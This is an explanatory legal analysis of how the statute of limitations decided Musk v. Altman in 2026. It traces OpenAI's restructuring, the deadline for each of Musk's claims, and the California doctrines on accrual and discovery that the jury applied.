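# The Statute of Limitations Ruling in Musk v. OpenAI

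## The dispute and the question of timing

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, accused the artificial intelligence company OpenAI and two of its leaders of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury of nine in Oakland, California, whose verdict the judge was free to accept or reject, found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court for the Northern District of California accepted the finding the same day and dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders broke a binding charitable commitment and profited from it.

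Musk sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; many OpenAI companies; and Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. Altman and Brockman had founded OpenAI with him. By the time he sued, Musk also controlled a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that the suit was an attempt to hurt a rival. Musk summed up his case on the witness stand by saying "it's not OK to steal a charity," according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

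### How OpenAI changed shape

The two sides agree on most of what happened but disagree about what it meant. On 15 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case against Musk without a trial. Her ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, sets out the undisputed facts.

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as people in every area. The founding papers committed the organisation to benefiting the public and ruled out private gain. They also promised to open-source its technology, or publish it for anyone to use, but less firmly than Musk's later account suggests. The certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI (2025) quoted in its request for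 judgment without a trial, committed the nonprofit only to "seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable".

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. The figure is $44 million in some filings in the case and around $45 million in Fortune (2025), but the difference did not affect the outcome. The $38 million included payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices, which Musk paid until September 2020. OpenAI's tax filings show about $133 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, so Musk supplied somewhat more than a quarter of that. He gave through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which are accounts that take legal ownership of a gift and pass it on at the donor's suggestion. OpenAI argued that giving this way cut off his right to sue, but Gonzalez Rogers disagreed.

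By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would never cover the cost of building AGI. The two sides disagree most about what happened next. According to OpenAI's (2024) timeline, Musk agreed that summer that a for-profit was the next step, then demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and the others turned him down. Emails in the court record also give Musk some support. On 20 September 2017 he told his co-founders to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman gave similar assurances. In private notes from that November, however, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp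 then it was a lie." (A b-corp, or benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) The judge thought a jury could read those notes as evidence of an intent to deceive, but no jury ever had to decide that question.

Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018, though OpenAI's filing gives the date as 21 February. He agreed to keep donating and advising, and he paid just under $10 million more in rent.

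On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Its investors and employees could earn a "capped return", with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. OpenAI's witness put the cap "north of $250 billion", which the subsidiary had to reach before the nonprofit shared in the residual returns. OpenAI then moved all of its employees, and substantially all of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed, into the for-profit side. OpenAI said publicly that the new company would put its mission ahead of returns. Musk's lead lawyer told the jury that Altman and his colleagues had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" from then on.

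Microsoft's money came in three large instalments, each with a limit on what Microsoft could take out:

- In July 2019 it agreed to invest $1 billion, with rights to profits of up to $20 billion.
- In March 2021 it added $2 billion, with a limit of $12 billion.
- In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it agreed to add $10 billion, with a limit that started at $60 billion and would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025.

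The 2023 deal matters most to Musk's case. According to the Daily Journal's summary, his lawyers described it as the moment OpenAI abandoned its profit caps. The terms in the January 2026 order do include a cap, but it rises by 20% a year and so doubles in about four years, which a donor might understandably regard as no cap at all.

OpenAI made the last change on 28 October 2025, while the lawsuit was under way, by converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which may pursue profit but must also weigh a stated public purpose. Microsoft took a 27 percent stake worth around $135 billion (Fortune, 2025). The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received equity worth about $130 billion, and OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), stressed in *Built to benefit everyone* that it remained in control. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes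 the result less warmly, as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. Both descriptions fit the facts, which is part of why the merits would have been hard to decide.

### What Musk claimed and what he asked for

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that case on 11 June, a day before a hearing on whether it stated any valid claim, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He and xAI eventually brought 26 claims against the OpenAI defendants. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them and put others, including antitrust claims, into a separate phase. Musk abandoned his contract claim. Three claims reached the jury in May 2026.

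The first claim, breach of charitable trust, was that Musk had given his money for a specific charitable purpose and that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken their legal duty to use it for that purpose. The second, unjust enrichment, was that the same defendants had received a benefit at Musk's expense that it would be unfair to let them keep. The third, aiding and abetting, was against Microsoft alone. Musk alleged that Microsoft knew of the breach and substantially helped those committing it.

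Musk's case depended on whether his gifts to OpenAI had created a charitable trust. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one, but a gift for a particular purpose can, such as money given to a hospital for medical research. Musk said he had given on two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it stay open source. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for the OpenAI defendants, told the jury that he had attached no conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. When Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's conversion while the case was pending, she indicated that the whole dispute would depend on this question. It ended fourteen months later on the statute of limitations instead.

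The claim against Microsoft required proof of actual knowledge, not just suspicion. Musk's best document was an email from early 2018 in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, reacted to Altman's commercial plans: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" The judge held that this and similar evidence was enough for a trial. But the claim could not survive on its own, because Microsoft could be liable for assisting a breach only if there had been one. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that once the jurors found the first two claims too late, they did not need to decide the one against Microsoft.

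Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to dismantle OpenAI's for-profit. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to hand over as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit; SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, put the maximum at $180 billion. None of the money would have gone to Musk. The sum is about 4,000 times what he gave because this kind of remedy is based on the defendants' gains rather than the plaintiff's losses. Gonzalez Rogers was holding a hearing on possible remedies when a court official handed her a note saying that the jury had reached its verdict.

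### Why a true claim can fail for being late

A statute of limitations is a law that sets how long a person has to sue after a claim arises. The period varies by claim, and the ones that mattered here were two or three years. If a defendant raises the defence and shows that the period ran out before the plaintiff filed, the claim fails, however strong it otherwise is.

That can look like a technicality that rewards wrongdoers, and sometimes it does reward them. Legal systems accept this for several reasons, which do not all apply equally to Musk's case.

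One reason for limiting the time to sue is that evidence is lost over time. Witnesses forget or die and papers disappear, so a defendant who could once have disproved a claim no longer can. This reason is the weakest one in this case. Witnesses at the 2026 trial did have to recall conversations from 2017, but the founders had argued by email, and Brockman had kept notes.

The second reason, that people need to be able to rely on how things stand, applies with much more force. After OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, Microsoft invested billions, employees took stakes, and the company's valuation grew to $852 billion by the time of the verdict. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion. Undoing the structure in 2019 would have affected a few people who had only just entered into it, while undoing it in 2026 would have upset years of transactions, many of them by people who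 had promised Musk nothing.

Deadlines also discourage strategic delay. Without one, a person who objects to a venture can wait and sue only if it succeeds, when the claim is worth more. OpenAI's lawyers accused Musk of something close to this, saying that he was unhappy because OpenAI had done so well without him. Musk replied that he had not been waiting. He said that OpenAI changed gradually and disclosed little, and that he did not discover the true extent of the change until 2023. If that is right, he was not delaying strategically, since nobody can deliberately hold back a claim they don't know they have. In such cases, California's discovery rule can delay the start of the limitations period until the plaintiff knew, or should have known, of the claim.

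A plaintiff who sues too late normally bears the loss himself. Because this case involved a charity, any money recovered would have gone to the nonprofit, so if there was a breach, the charity and the public it serves bore the loss from Musk's delay. However, state attorneys general, as well as donors, can enforce a charitable trust, and California's declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025.

Timing and merits are separate questions, and a defendant may contest both. OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that even if it had, Musk knew about the events he called a breach long before he sued. A jury that accepts the second argument does not need to decide the first. Musk had the harder task because his arguments on the two questions had to be consistent. The public launch of a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 helped him show that OpenAI had changed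 course, but it also helped OpenAI show that he could have known this at the time.

So the case came down to dates. Musk pointed to 2023, when the $10 billion Microsoft deal became public. OpenAI pointed to 2017, when he stopped his quarterly gifts, and to 2019. The main events are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever found OpenAI as a nonprofit |
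| September 2017 | Musk tells his co-founders to leave or continue as a nonprofit; Altman says he favours the nonprofit |
| 20 February 2018 | Musk resigns from the board |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
| 14 September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment to OpenAI |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests a further $2 billion |
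| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest a further $10 billion |
| 29 February 2024 | Musk sues in state court; he withdraws the case on 11 June |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring |
| 15 January 2026 | Gonzalez Rogers sends the main claims to trial |
| 27 April 2026 | Jury selection begins in Oakland |
| 18 May 2026 | The jury finds the claims too late; the judge accepts the finding and dismisses them |

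## Working out the deadline for each claim

Each of Musk's three claims had a different cut-off date, found by counting back the limitations period from the day he sued the defendant in question. If Musk knew or should have known of the claim before that date, he sued too late. The periods below are those Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave the jury, as reported in Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans*. The defendants are those on the verdict form, as listed in Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*.

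| Claim | Defendants | Period | Musk sued them on | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, the OpenAI nonprofit | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The same, plus OpenAI's for-profit company | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

Microsoft has a separate date because Musk left it out of his August complaint and added it in November. A plaintiff who adds a defendant normally cannot use the original filing date for claims against that defendant.

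Piedmont Exedra gives Microsoft's cut-off correctly as 14 November 2021, but a few paragraphs later misprints the year as 2022. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), which reports on the verdict form itself, has November 2021. The example in the Piedmont Exedra article also fits only 2021. Microsoft's lawyer argued that a post Musk wrote in September 2020 showed the suit was more than a year late. Three years from September 2020 ends in September 2023, about fourteen months before Musk sued Microsoft.

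Microsoft made its first two investments in OpenAI before all three cut-off dates and its third, in January 2023, after them. Musk therefore needed to convince the jury that the 2023 deal was different in kind from the earlier ones. His lawyer Steven Molo called it a "horse of a different color" in his closing argument. Neither side relied much on anything that happened between August 2021 and August 2022, so the extra year on the trust claim probably didn't affect the result.

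### Where the two and three years come from

Federal courts apply a state's time limits to claims under that state's law, so California's limits govern these claims. The two-year limit for unjust enrichment comes from section 339 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, which covers obligations not based on a written document.

The parties did not initially agree on the time limit for the unjust enrichment claim. When OpenAI (2025) asked in October for judgment without a trial, it argued that the limit depended on Musk's legal theory. He had three years if he was claiming that OpenAI got his money by fraud, but two if he was claiming in quasi-contract, where the law treats a defendant as if it had agreed to give a benefit back. At a hearing on 7 January 2026, Musk conceded that his theory was quasi-contract. Gonzalez Rogers then applied the two-year limit in her order of 15 January, which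 FindLaw published.

Musk's quasi-contract theory meant accepting a limitations period one year shorter, but it helped him respond to OpenAI's separate argument that a plaintiff who sues for fraud cannot bring an unjust enrichment claim over the same conduct. Musk could answer that his unjust enrichment claim rested on an implied agreement, not deceit, and the judge let it go forward for that reason.

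OpenAI argued that the quasi-contract claim was late whether the limit was two years or three. It said a quasi-contract claim over payments arises no later than the last payment, which Musk made on 14 September 2020. A two-year limit would then have expired in September 2022 and a three-year limit in September 2023, but Musk did not file his federal suit until August 2024.

It is less clear which statute sets the three-year deadline for breach of charitable trust. The January order cites a three-year statute, section 338(d) of the same code, but for Musk's fraud claims, which did not reach the jury. It names no statute for the trust claim because OpenAI had not asked for judgment on the ground that this claim was late.

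For the breach of trust claim, the closest statute is probably section 16460 of California's Probate Code, which gives trust beneficiaries three years to sue from when they discovered the breach or should have discovered it. Musk was a donor, not a beneficiary, so the section doesn't fit exactly, but section 338(d) of the Code of Civil Procedure would also set a three-year limit if the breach involved fraud.

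There was at least an argument for a longer limit. In *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), a California appeals court said that a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that a trustee owes, has a limit of three years if the breach was fraudulent and four if it was not. A four-year limit would have moved Musk's cut-off back to 5 August 2020, so his September 2020 post complaining that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI would have fallen inside the period. But the public launch of OpenAI LP in March 2019 would still have fallen outside it, so the longer limit would not have answered OpenAI's main argument.

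At trial, both sides argued on the basis of a three-year limit. Musk's timeline was meant to place the breach within that period, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Law360 reported that the defendants replied that OpenAI had spent his donations years before that period began.

The three-year limit on the claim against Microsoft follows from the same rule, because the court in *American Master Lease* also held that a claim for aiding and abetting a wrong generally has the same time limit as the wrong itself.

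### How OpenAI raised the defence

Courts do not normally apply a statute of limitations unless the defendant pleads it, and a defendant who fails to plead it can lose the defence. OpenAI (2025) pleaded it on 9 April in its answer to Musk's complaint, as the sixth of twelve defences. In a single sentence, OpenAI asserted that "the applicable statutes of limitations" bar the complaint "in whole or in part", without specifying a statute, period or date.

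The judge had put most of the case on hold five days before OpenAI made its brief plea, and breach of charitable trust was the only claim OpenAI was answering in full. OpenAI did not argue the timing of that claim in its October motion, but it could still take the point to the jury because it had raised it at the outset.

The same answer raised two related defences, laches and acquiescence. Laches bars a claim because of unreasonable and harmful delay, regardless of the fixed deadline. Acquiescence is the argument that Musk knew the relevant facts and either consented or failed to object. Musk's complaint had already alleged that the defendants hid their conduct and that he could not have discovered it even by careful inquiry, but OpenAI denied this.

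Before trial, OpenAI used the defence mainly against the fraud claims. It first asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss them, arguing that Altman had told Musk about the for-profit in 2019, more than three years before he sued. She declined, according to Courthouse News, because Altman's email did not concern OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the centre of the alleged promises. She also said she could not decide the point on the record she had at that stage. In January 2026 she again left timing for trial, this time because the two sides had given competing accounts of when Musk should have known.

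### The state suit that Musk withdrew

The court counted back from August 2024 in both the January order and the jury instructions. Some accounts, including The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, instead measure Musk's delay from the state suit of 29 February 2024.

A withdrawn suit generally does not pause the limitations period. The California Supreme Court stated in *Wood v. Elling Corp.* (1977) that, unless a statute provides otherwise, a plaintiff cannot subtract the time that a dismissed suit was pending. The new suit has to be on time by its own filing date.

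A court can pause the limitations period out of fairness, an exception called equitable tolling. In *Addison v. State of California* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed it for plaintiffs who had sued promptly in a federal court that then found it had no jurisdiction. The plaintiffs had acted in good faith, and the defendants had known about the claims from the start.

Musk could have argued that OpenAI had known about his complaint since February 2024, but the rest of the comparison goes against him. No court dismissed the first case; he withdrew it himself. Fortune (2025) describes it as a suit for breach of contract, and he later abandoned his contract claim in the federal case. The January order does not mention any request for tolling on this ground. The judge records only one answer to the timing defence, which is that he discovered the wrong late.

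The cut-offs would have been about five months earlier if the court had treated the federal case as filed on 29 February 2024, and 103 days earlier if it had only paused the clock while the state suit was pending.

| Claim | Actual cut-off | Counting from the state suit | Pausing the clock during the state suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 5 August 2021 | 1 March 2021 | 24 April 2021 |
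| Unjust enrichment | 5 August 2022 | 1 March 2022 | 24 April 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting | 14 November 2021 | No change | No change |

(The dates in the third column are 1 March because 2021 and 2022 had no 29 February. Microsoft's date stays the same because Musk did not sue it until November 2024.)

Microsoft's $2 billion investment of March 2021 is the only notable event that the earlier date might have brought inside the three-year period. A pause would not have brought in even that investment. It was of little use to Musk anyway, because he said he had seen no problem with it at the time. OpenAI's evidence about what he knew came mostly from 2017 to 2020, before any of these dates. If OpenAI was right that the unjust enrichment claim arose no later than Musk's last payment, even the state suit was too late for that claim.

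### Whole claims, not just old damages

Press coverage of the verdict often gets the limits wrong. The Ringer (2026) swaps the two periods, giving two years for charitable trust and three for unjust enrichment. Law360 refers to "the three-year statute of limitations" as if one limit governed all of Musk's claims. MLex also overlooks the two-year limit, giving August 2021 as the date for every claim except the one against Microsoft. FindLaw's news article gets both periods right.

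The mistake matters to anyone checking the outcome. If Musk had learned of the alleged wrong in early 2022, his claim for breach of charitable trust would have been in time, but his claim for unjust enrichment would have been too late.

The two sides were arguing about more than damages from before August 2021, and overlooking this is a more serious misunderstanding. In some cases, only the older damages are in dispute. If a landlord overcharges a tenant every month for ten years, a court may treat each overcharge as a separate wrong, so the tenant can recover all but the oldest ones. Under that approach, Musk could have lost everything related to 2019 and still sought the gains from the 2023 deal.

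The judge, however, instructed the jurors that a claim Musk had brought too late was out of the case altogether, according to Piedmont Exedra. Swift (2026) reports in *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call* that the verdict form had three questions on the statute of limitations. The jurors ticked "YES" for the ones on charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which Chakraborty explains as a finding that the statute barred those claims.

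*How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) reproduces an official statement of the verdict, which uses the same all-or-nothing language: the two claims "are barred by the Statute of Limitations". The statement does not separate earlier events from later ones. Musk therefore lost his complaint about the January 2023 deal along with the rest, although he had sued OpenAI within nineteen months of it.

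## Deciding when the clock started

To apply the cut-off dates, the jury had to decide when each claim arose and when Musk should have known about it. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to answer those questions herself. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), dated 16 March, she left the jury to decide whether Musk had filed each claim in time. There was no separate trial on timing, so the jurors heard the evidence of betrayal and the evidence of lateness together.

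### From accrual to inquiry notice

A claim normally accrues, and the clock starts, when the last element of the claim occurs. Gonzalez Rogers took this rule from *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions*, a 2013 decision of the California Supreme Court. In *Norgart v. Upjohn* (1999), the same court had reduced the elements of every claim to a wrong, a harm, and a causal link between them. The plaintiff's knowledge is irrelevant at this stage.

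Under this rule alone, the clock on the charitable trust claim is unlikely to have started in 2017, because OpenAI was still wholly a nonprofit and had not yet broken any promise to remain one. Musk testified that he began to suspect that year that he was being swindled. That could have started the clock on a claim that Altman and Brockman had lied to him, but his fraud claims did not reach the jury. His suspicion still mattered, because a donor who is already suspicious has less excuse for not asking questions when a for-profit subsidiary appears two years later.

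The accrual date is harder to determine for unjust enrichment, which requires both receiving a benefit and unjustly keeping it. OpenAI counted from Musk's last payment, in September 2020, but that date fits the first element better than the second. If OpenAI honoured its implied agreement with Musk until 2023, it was not keeping his money unjustly before then, and the claim could not have existed in 2020. Gonzalez Rogers did not have to resolve this in her January order because she left timing to the jury.

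The discovery rule delays the start of the limitations period for people who had no way of knowing that anyone had wronged them. The delay ends when they suspect wrongdoing, because California courts count suspicion as discovery.

The leading case is *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988). Jolly's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, while pregnant with her. By 1978 Jolly suspected that the drug had injured her and that somebody was to blame, but she did not know which company had made the pills. She sued in 1981, after another case had made it possible to sue DES manufacturers without identifying the right one. The California Supreme Court held that she was too late because she had to look for the facts once she suspected wrongdoing.

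This is called inquiry notice. Someone who knows enough to make a reasonable person investigate has to investigate, and the clock runs in the meantime. *Norgart* is stricter still. A couple's daughter killed herself in 1985 with an overdose of prescription drugs, including the sleeping pill Halcion, and they sued Halcion's maker in 1991. The court held that the clock starts when plaintiffs suspect that someone has done something wrong to them, in the everyday sense of "wrong", even if they have no legal theory.

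*Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005) can give plaintiffs more time to sue. Fox suffered complications after stomach surgery and sued her surgeon. When the surgeon testified, she learned that a surgical stapler might have malfunctioned, and she added its manufacturer to the suit. The court held that suspecting the surgeon had not necessarily started the clock on her claim against the manufacturer. If a diligent investigation turns up only one kind of wrongdoing, the plaintiff can still bring a later claim over a wholly different kind. But the court also held that plaintiffs are presumed to know whatever a reasonable investigation would have shown, even if they never investigated.

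*Jolly* and *Norgart* clearly favor OpenAI, because under them Musk only needed to know enough in 2019 to suspect that OpenAI was breaking its word, even if he did not know the terms of every contract. *Fox* helps Musk if the 2023 deal was a different kind of wrong from anything he could have suspected earlier, but it helps OpenAI if he could have learned what he needed to know by asking a few pointed questions in 2019.

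Publicity alone probably would not have started the clock. In *Nelson v. Indevus Pharmaceuticals* (2006), a California appeals court refused to assume that a woman who had taken a diet drug knew of its dangers from news reports. Musk could make little use of that ruling, since Altman had sent him the plans for the for-profit directly.

### What the judge told the jury

According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, the jurors were to find a claim too late if Musk knew or should have known before its cut-off date that he had a claim he could bring. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026) explains the verdict in nearly the same terms and adds that the test for what he should have known is "reasonable diligence".

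If the jurors heard the test in those words, it was slightly more favorable to Musk than the case law. Knowing that you "have a claim" sounds like a legal conclusion, whereas under *Norgart* a layman's suspicion is enough. Subburam gives a longer version that is closer to the cases. It required Musk to show that before the cut-off he had not discovered the harm, did not know of facts that would have made a reasonable person suspect it, and could not have found those facts with reasonable diligence.

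Subburam also explains that OpenAI first had to prove that the alleged harm occurred before 5 August 2021. If it succeeded, Musk then had to prove that he was excusably unaware of the harm. California's model jury instructions divide the burden in the same way, which matters when the evidence is evenly balanced. A juror who could not decide whether OpenAI had breached the trust before that date should have sided with Musk. If the juror was sure of an earlier breach but could not decide whether Musk should have noticed it, the juror should have sided with OpenAI.

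OpenAI's burden had been much heavier in January, when, to win without a trial, it had to show that no reasonable jury could accept Musk's account of what he knew. Gonzalez Rogers quoted an appeals court that had called this burden "extremely difficult" in a fraud case. So her refusal to end the case at that stage does not show that she thought Musk's account was likely to be true.

### One breach or two

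If OpenAI breached the trust by launching its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Musk knew enough to suspect it at the time, the three-year limit on the trust claim expired in March 2022, more than two years before he sued. If the first breach was instead the $10 billion Microsoft deal in January 2023, he filed every claim before its deadline, including the one with a two-year limit.

| Claim | Musk sued | Deadline if the clock started in 2019 | Deadline if it started in January 2023 |
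|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 5 August 2024 | March 2022 | January 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment | 5 August 2024 | March 2021 | January 2025 |
| Aiding and abetting | 14 November 2024 | July 2022 | January 2026 |

(Microsoft's 2019 clock starts in July, when it first invested, because it could not have assisted a breach before it was involved. Counting the unjust enrichment claim from Musk's last payment instead would move the 2019 deadline to September 2022, which is still too early to save it.)

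The result depended on whether the 2023 deal was a new wrong or the continuation of one that Musk already had reason to know about. According to the Daily Journal, he argued that the breach "wasn't complete" until 2023, or that he at least was not aware of it until then.

These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If no breach occurred before 2023, no claim had accrued by then, and OpenAI's defence would fail at its first step. But if Musk had missed an earlier breach, he had to prove that his ignorance was reasonable.

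Musk testified that the 2019 structure did not violate the nonprofit's purpose because investors' profits were capped. But in January his lawyers had argued that the cap was "illusory" and that OpenAI had hidden this from him. The 2019 structure might have been harmless, as he said, if the cap was real. If it was a sham, the breach seems to have happened in 2019, and he needed the discovery rule to excuse his delay in suing.

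There is a reasonable case that the January 2023 deal was different. Microsoft's maximum return on the new investment was three times that on its first, and the cap was due to rise every year. The deal also expanded Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Investors put their money into a new company, OpenAI Global, which replaced the 2019 subsidiary. In February 2022, Altman had shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that included removing the nonprofit from "formal control", although the deal did not go that far.

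But almost everything in the 2023 deal had a smaller counterpart in 2019. Microsoft had already exchanged cash for a limited share of the profits and supplied the computing power. It had also obtained an exclusive licence to one of OpenAI's models for a year, and OpenAI could not open-source the model during that time. If Musk's gifts required OpenAI to stay open source, that licence is hard to reconcile with the condition, whatever happened to the profit caps later.

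The clock does not restart just because the harm grows. The California Supreme Court held in *Davies v. Krasna* (1975), a dispute over a writer's story idea, that the limitations period begins once a plaintiff has suffered appreciable harm, even if the full amount is still uncertain. If the 2019 launch had already harmed the charity in a way that entitled Musk to sue, he could not wait to see how much the harm would grow.

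Musk's lawyers had a good analogy for the distinction they needed. They compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. Opening a gift shop is no breach of trust, so a donor who sees one open has no reason to call a lawyer. But the timing is a problem for Musk. OpenAI moved its staff and nearly all of its technology to the for-profit side after the 2019 launch, and that move seems closer to selling the Picassos than a financing deal four years later does.

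Musk's answer was that nobody told him. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had shared with him the size of the cap or the scale of the transfer. This is probably the best version of Musk's timing argument, but because it relies on late discovery, he has to explain why a major donor and former co-chair, told that the charity was creating a for-profit company, could not have found out by asking what the company would own.

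### Continuous accrual

Musk would have had an easier task if he could have treated each Microsoft deal as a separate wrong with its own deadline. California courts allow this in some cases under a theory called continuous accrual, and *Aryeh* is again the leading authority. Aryeh leased copiers from Canon and paid by the copy. He alleged that Canon's technicians ran test copies and billed him for them. He had noticed inflated readings years before he sued in 2008, so the lower courts dismissed his case, but the California Supreme Court revived it. Canon had a recurring duty not to overcharge, so each improper bill started a new four-year period, and Aryeh could seek to recover charges from the four years before he sued.

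Musk proposed a similar theory before trial, and Gonzalez Rogers rejected it. According to SOURCE // NEWS's *To Bolster OpenAI Lawsuit, Musk Offers to Donate All Damages*, she considered it legally unsound because it would let charitable donors sue indefinitely, and she would not instruct the jury on it.

Her concern makes most sense if the alleged wrong is that OpenAI operated as a for-profit business. OpenAI did that every day, and a charitable trust can last forever, so a donor who knew of the wrong could wait decades to sue and still be in time. It is also somewhat reasonable to argue that OpenAI changed its structure once, in 2019, and that Canon's monthly bills are a poor comparison.

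The concern is weaker when applied to the January 2023 deal alone. That deal was a single, dated transaction, and a donor who relied on it would have had only three years to sue over it. Under *Aryeh*, Musk also could not have used it to recover for the 2019 or 2021 deals. The theory would have limited his case to the newest and largest deal, which was the one he said he cared about.

Without the instruction, persuading the jurors that the 2023 deal was a fresh betrayal might not have been enough for Musk. According to Local News Matters, a claim that he should have known about before the cut-off was excluded from the case. He therefore needed the jurors to believe that nothing OpenAI did before August 2021 had given him reason to suspect a breach.

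### Repudiation, reassurance and concealment

Three other doctrines deal with plaintiffs who delay because they trust the defendant.

Under the oldest rule, courts traditionally did not start the clock on an express trust until the trustee openly disowned it ("repudiation") and the beneficiary knew. The US Supreme Court explained the rule in *Speidel v. Henrici* (1887), when it ruled against a man who had sued the trustees of a religious commune some fifty years after leaving it. The rule exists because a beneficiary can normally assume that a trustee is holding the property for him, and should not have to sue to check.

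In theory, this could have helped Musk a great deal. OpenAI has never announced that it was abandoning its charitable purpose, in 2019 or since. To argue that it had repudiated the trust in 2019, OpenAI would first have had to concede, at least for the sake of argument, that a trust existed.

Repudiation does not seem to have played a part in the case, however. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss it in January, and the instruction that Local News Matters describes concerns Musk's knowledge rather than any repudiation by OpenAI. The doctrine might not have helped Musk much anyway, because California's Probate Code now starts the clock at discovery. A court could also have treated the transfer of the charity's staff and technology to a company with private investors as repudiation by conduct, if Musk knew enough about it.

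Musk argued that he had relied on reassurances. California courts expect less vigilance from people dealing with someone who owes them a duty of loyalty. In *Hobart v. Hobart Estate Co.* (1945), a dispute over shares in a family company, the state's Supreme Court accepted that facts that would normally call for investigation may not arouse suspicion in such a relationship, so a trustee's reassurance can excuse some delay. Musk told the jury that he had been "a little unsettled" but took the reassurances at face value, and that he concluded only around late 2022 that OpenAI was breaking the deal, according to techyes' *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*.

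Subburam makes a little too much of the judge's finding in January that a jury could believe Musk had justifiably relied on such statements. Justifiable reliance is an element of fraud, and a plaintiff can prove it without having sued on time. But Gonzalez Rogers used the same reasoning to reject OpenAI's argument that the clock had undoubtedly started in 2017, so the finding had some bearing on timing.

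The jurors could take the reassurances into account in deciding what Musk should have known. Local News Matters does not mention any separate instruction that a donor may be less vigilant towards a trustee. Altman's 2017 statement that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure was a good reason not to worry in 2018, but a much weaker one after OpenAI had announced a for-profit.

Fraudulent concealment applies when the defendant has hidden the claim. The California Supreme Court held in *Sanchez v. South Hoover Hospital* (1976) that concealment pauses the clock, but only until the plaintiff discovers the claim or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The doctrine therefore stops helping the plaintiff at about the same point as the discovery rule does.

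Musk alleged concealment in his complaint, and in January he argued that OpenAI's public statements were "bare bones" and left out the most important details. Gonzalez Rogers treated this as part of the dispute about discovery. She did not rule on concealment as a separate doctrine, and the reported jury instruction does not mention it. The jurors may have believed that OpenAI hid a good deal from Musk and still found that what he could see was enough to start the clock.

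### The awkward position of each side

OpenAI had to tell the jury that Musk should have known about his claim years earlier, and also that he never had one. Local News Matters calls this an "interesting dance" but not quite a contradiction, which seems right. OpenAI only had to argue that if the for-profit was a betrayal in 2024, it was already one in 2019. A jury can decide when a plaintiff learned of the events he calls wrongful without deciding whether they were wrongful.

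Microsoft's version was more uncomfortable because it combined two claims that were in tension. Microsoft said that its thorough due diligence before investing had given it no reason to think OpenAI wasn't free to take its money. It also said that Musk, who lacked the access Microsoft had, should have known by September 2020 that he had a claim. Both can be true, because Musk was the one person certain to know what conditions he had put on his gifts. But Microsoft's account of its due diligence made it easier for Musk to say that the deals had looked innocent to him too.

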